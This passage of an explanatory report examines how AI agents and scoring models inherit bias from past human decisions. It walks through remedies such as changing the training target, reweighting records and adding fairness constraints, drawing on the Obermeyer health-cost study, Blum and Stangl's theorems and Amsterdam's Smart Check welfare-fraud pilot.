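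Wu and colleagues also replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that people associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted applicants strongly by group, with indexes from 1.21 to 1.52, but now each group tended to get the same jobs in every game. The models seem to have relied mainly on stereotypes they already had. An employer's agent could start with such stereotypes, and its own results could then seem to confirm them, because it would never learn how the people it passed over would have done.

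## What reduces inherited bias, and at what cost?

An organization can start to reduce inherited bias before training, when it chooses what its agent will learn to predict. Later it can correct the records, restrict what training may produce, or give the agent written rules. Most of these remedies require an assumption about something the decision log doesn't contain, such as which refusals were wrong.

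### Changing the target

The best-known evidence comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for programs offering extra nursing and appointments. The programs were meant for people with complex medical needs, but the algorithm used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

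Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically selected people for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care, and that doctors may have treated them differently. Medical spending carries the effects of many past decisions, although it isn't strictly a decision label.

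The researchers then trained three new models on the same records, without using race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Training target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
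| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained to predict illness was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. Whether the first result is a drawback depends on what the program is for.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm's target to an index that combined health with cost, the difference fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They had not yet put the new version into use when the paper appeared.

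This remedy requires a better target for the model to predict. The hospital had one because it kept diagnoses and test results, but a retailer has nothing comparable for refunds. A lender or employer can use outcomes, but to learn how people it would normally turn away perform, it may have to accept some of them, as the exploring hiring model did.

An organization that has to keep a flawed target can still choose the agent's inputs carefully. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that supplying every available fact, as developers often do, can make a model worse at predicting the outcome that matters. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there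 catch a larger share of offenses. Yet a model trained to predict arrests gives that person a higher risk score. Removing neighborhood from the inputs makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

For a model that is linear in the input, they prove that the developer should leave the input out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it raises the recorded target but lowers the true one, or the reverse. A refund agent could meet this condition if it saw both a customer's past refusals and a postcode where staff refused too many claims. The data seldom show how an input relates to the true outcome, so the developer has to argue the point from other knowledge. If the errors in the target are purely random, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

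### Correcting the records

When staff decisions are the only available target, a developer can try to correct them. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed two simple ways to do it. In relabeling, a model ranks the cases, and the developer changes the disfavored group's strongest refusals into approvals and the favored group's weakest approvals into refusals until the approval rates match. Reweighting leaves every decision as it was but changes how much each one counts in training. A case from group g with decision y gets the weight

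$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Reweighing gives each past case a weight before the agent learns from it. The weight is the expected share of cases with the same group and decision, if decisions were unrelated to group, divided by their actual share. Suppose a retailer's staff refunded 70% of claims from group A and 40% from the equally large group B. Each refund then counts as 0.79 of a case in A and 1.38 in B, while each refusal counts as 1.5 cases in A and 0.75 in B. Both groups now have a weighted refund rate of 55%, and an agent that sees only postcodes learns that rate for every postcode, which leaves no gap between the groups.

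The calculation assumes that the groups' cases were equally strong. The first of the two invented lenders treated similar files alike but approved 50% of group A and 38% of group B, because B had fewer strong files. Reweighting treats that whole difference as bias. An agent that could tell the groups apart would then approve 76% of strong files from A and 84% of strong files from B, a gap that was absent from the staff's decisions. The developer can avoid this by computing weights separately for strong and weak files, but first has to decide which files are comparable.

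Blum and Stangl analyze a version of reweighting that gives extra weight only to approvals from group B, until the approved share matches group A's. They prove that this produces the best classifier if staff wrongly refused some deserving members of B, or if some of B's deserving cases never reached the log. It can fail when wrongful refusals combine with missing records. Suppose 800 customers from B have a complaint and 200 of them deserve a refund, the same proportion as in A. Staff talk 400 of the undeserving customers out of filing, then wrongly refuse 100 of the 200 deserving claims. The log shows 100 refunds among 400 claims, or 25%, the same as in A. Reweighting changes nothing, even though staff refused half of B's deserving claims. Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum developed a more complex reweighting method for biased labels, but Blum and Stangl point out that it doesn't cover this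 combination either.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only an agent that decides by a cut-off. In the earlier example, 90% of strong-looking cases deserve approval, but staff wrongly refuse 45% of the deserving ones from B. If half of all cases look strong and only 10% of the rest deserve approval, the reweighted agent learns a 72% probability of approval for strong cases from B, compared with 90% for those from A. With a 50% cut-off, it approves all strong cases from both groups. If it instead approved cases at the rates it had learned, a gap of 18 percentage points would remain between strong cases from A and B.

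### Constraining the training

A developer can also leave the log unchanged and restrict which policies training may choose. Blum and Stangl's main result concerns the equal opportunity restriction, which requires the agent to approve the same share of deserving cases in each group. Nobody knows which cases were deserving, so the developer checks this on the cases that staff approved.

This works if staff's wrongful refusals fell at random among deserving members of B, because the ones they approved are then a fair sample of all the deserving ones. Without the constraint, the most accurate classifier in the example refuses every case from B. The constraint would force a classifier that refused all of B to refuse all of A too, and so to disagree with staff about every approval in A. Approving the strong cases in both groups therefore becomes the better choice.

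If the log is biased only through wrongful refusals, the constraint leads to the best classifier when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0$$

Here r is group B's share of all cases, ν is the share of deserving B cases that staff wrongly refused, and η is the share of strong-looking cases that don't deserve approval, which is also the share of weak-looking cases that do. The first term reflects what the classifier loses in group A by refusing everyone, and the second reflects what it loses or gains in group B. If the groups are equally large and η is 0.1, the condition holds until staff wrongly refuse about 89% of deserving cases from B. If B makes up 80% of cases and η is 0.3, the condition fails once they wrongly refuse about 36%, and the most accurate policy that satisfies the constraint is then to refuse everyone in both groups.

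The theorem also assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of strong files in each group, and files that are equally informative for both groups. Its weakest assumption is probably that deserving applicants in group B are refused at random. An officer who sets a higher bar for group B refuses its borderline applicants instead, so the proof doesn't cover that officer.

Equalized odds, a stricter rule, can do worse. It also requires the agent to approve the same share of undeserving cases in each group. In the log, the "undeserving" cases from B include people whom staff wrongly refused. The best classifier would approve many of them and so violate the rule. Requiring equal overall approval rates fails when B's good cases are missing from the log, because the agent then has to approve weak cases from B to equalize the rates.

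Under Blum and Stangl's assumptions, requiring equal opportunity does not reduce true accuracy and usually improves it, but it lowers agreement with staff. A company that chose an agent for its agreement with staff, as Franglen did at St George's, would reject the better policy.

### Aiming to beat past decisions

These methods require the developer to choose a definition of fairness. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) try to avoid that choice by training a model to outperform past decisions on accuracy and several measures of fairness at once. Suppose one set of staff decisions has a 20% error rate and a fairness gap of 10 points, and another has a 17% error rate and a gap of 14 points. A model with an 18% error rate and a gap of 6 points beats the first set on both measures, but the second only on the gap.

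For each measure k, training penalizes the model by

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,[f_k(\text{model}) - f_k(\text{staff})] + 1\big)$$

where f is the error rate or the size of an unfair difference, so lower is better. The penalty disappears once the model wins by a margin of 1/α, a setting that the method also learns. With α at 50, the margin is two percentage points. The model in the example then has no penalty for errors against the first set of decisions and a penalty of 1.5 against the second. Training reduces the total over all measures and all sets of decisions.

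Memarrast and colleagues tested this by predicting income from census records and reoffending from criminal records. Their models beat between 96% and 100% of the reference decisions on error rate and three measures of unfairness at once. A competing method designed to balance the same three measures beat between 0% and 42%. In one of the four tests, two simpler methods also beat every reference decision. In the census test without added noise, the new method had a higher error rate than the competing method, 21.1% against 19.6%.

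The researchers generated the reference decisions with existing fairness algorithms rather than collecting them from people. In some tests, they first randomly altered 20% of the labels and group memberships. Staff bias is systematic, so these tests provide little evidence of how the method would handle it. The method also requires the right answer to each case. If a retailer used its staff's decisions as the right answers, staff would have an error rate of zero, which no agent could beat. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that beating staff is a low standard if staff are very unfair.

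### Replacing precedent with written policy

An organization can avoid copying past decisions altogether by giving the agent a written policy to apply. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (October 2026), Han, Kang and colleagues found that how well an agent does this depends on whether it has encountered the policy before. They tested a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters. For each request, it read a policy and chose one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, passing the case to a person or refusing.

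The assistant chose correctly about 94% of the time on the kinds of policy it had trained on, whether or not it reasoned first. The researchers then wrote 300 cases under new policies, with a hidden program computing the right action for each. The assistant got 70.7% of these right without reasoning and 88.0% with it. The difference was larger on 30 pairs of cases where changing one condition changed the right action. The assistant got both cases right in 36.7% of pairs without reasoning and in 80.0% with it.

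Han and colleagues also tried extra training on contrasting cases. It helped with distinctions those cases covered, such as when to look something up instead of answering directly. The cases did not cover when to refuse a request and when to pass it to a person, a distinction that matters a good deal to a customer with an unusual claim, and the training brought no clear improvement there.

Reasoning made the agent slower and less consistent. On familiar policies, the version that reasoned and wrote out its decision took about nine seconds, while the version that did neither took less than a tenth of a second. The reasoning version also chose a different action after a restart in 3.0% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the other version. These changes in action are random as far as anyone knows, but they mean that two customers with the same claim can get different answers.

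The study supports letting the agent reason when an organization replaces old decisions with new written rules. The organization should still expect mistakes in about one case in eight if its policies are as hard as those in the study. The study didn't compare policy with precedent, because every version of the assistant could read the policy, and it didn't measure bias between groups.

Written rules can also treat groups unequally. Earnest penalized applicants from certain colleges under a rule that people had chosen. If the retailer told its agent to refund only claims with a photograph, group B would still get fewer refunds, because fewer of that group's claims include one. But writing a rule down makes it easier to see and to argue about. It also forces the company either to abolish unwritten exceptions, such as the waiver for loyal customers, or to state who qualifies.

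### Amsterdam's live test

Few organizations have published what happened when they corrected a model for bias and then used it on real people. Amsterdam did this for Smart Check, a model meant to help decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) analyzes the model and its results using documents, code and totals that the city supplied.

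The city trained Smart Check on past investigations, using labels that recorded whether staff had judged each application "investigation worthy". The city admitted that these judgments were open to interpretation. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnicity. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but in practice staff flagged only about 7% of the relevant population.

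Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship fared worse than Dutch citizens on three of four measures:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
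| Wrongly flagged, among applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. When staff made the decisions under the old process, non-Dutch applicants appeared slightly less likely than Dutch ones to face a needless investigation, and women more likely than men. So the model hadn't simply copied the staff's bias, at least as the city measured it. Its training cases were a selected group, and that selection or the subjective labels may have introduced a different bias.

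The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications labeled worthy of investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the opposite among the others. On the past applications, this nearly removed the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. But it widened the difference on the last measure in the table, and the model became less fair to full-time parents. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. An imperfect model generally can't equalize all these measures when the groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, but a better model can sometimes improve several at once.

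In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model was biased in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

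The city's own accounts are more favorable. Before the pilot results were in, the city said in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that its analysis showed the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found better performance and fewer wrongful flags than under the old method, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But a version of the joint investigation republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city found the system "still not fair and effective".

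These accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model replaced the old process completely during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two under the same conditions. The excess flags probably arose because a model trained mostly on suspicious cases will flag too many ordinary ones unless someone raises its cut-off. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and some of it may be chance. The pilot is good evidence that a correction can look successful on old cases and fail on new ones, but weak evidence that reweighting caused the reversal.

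### Human review and group data

Smart Check only flagged applications for review. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated if the flag seemed justified, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. Such checks can stop a wrongful refusal, but an investigation may involve bank statements and home visits, so a reviewer who approves a needless one allows some harm even if the final decision is correct.

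The hospital study is one of the few to measure how much reviewers correct bias. Doctors saw information about patients with scores above the middle of the range and considered whether to enroll them. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than a different training target would have.

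Reviewers who tend to follow the agent will correct even less. An organization can learn more from review if staff decide a random sample of cases before seeing the agent's answer. This takes staff time, but it provides the comparison that Amsterdam lacked.

Reweighting and fairness constraints require the developer to know each person's group during training, even if the agent never sees it when making decisions. Comparing results between groups requires the same information, so an organization that deletes this data to avoid discrimination can no longer detect it. Amsterdam had the data but couldn't legally share individual records, so it ran journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

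A sample of records may be enough for some purposes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible training targets, including medical costs and chronic conditions. The method used only 1,024 patient records, balanced by race. Measuring a small treatment gap would take many more records.

The law requires some organizations to do this work. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for that purpose under strict conditions. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers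 from screening people with AI unless they conduct a bias audit, as Lighthouse Reports notes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal results where nobody intended to discriminate. That order didn't repeal state law, and three months later Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest, which requires yearly testing.
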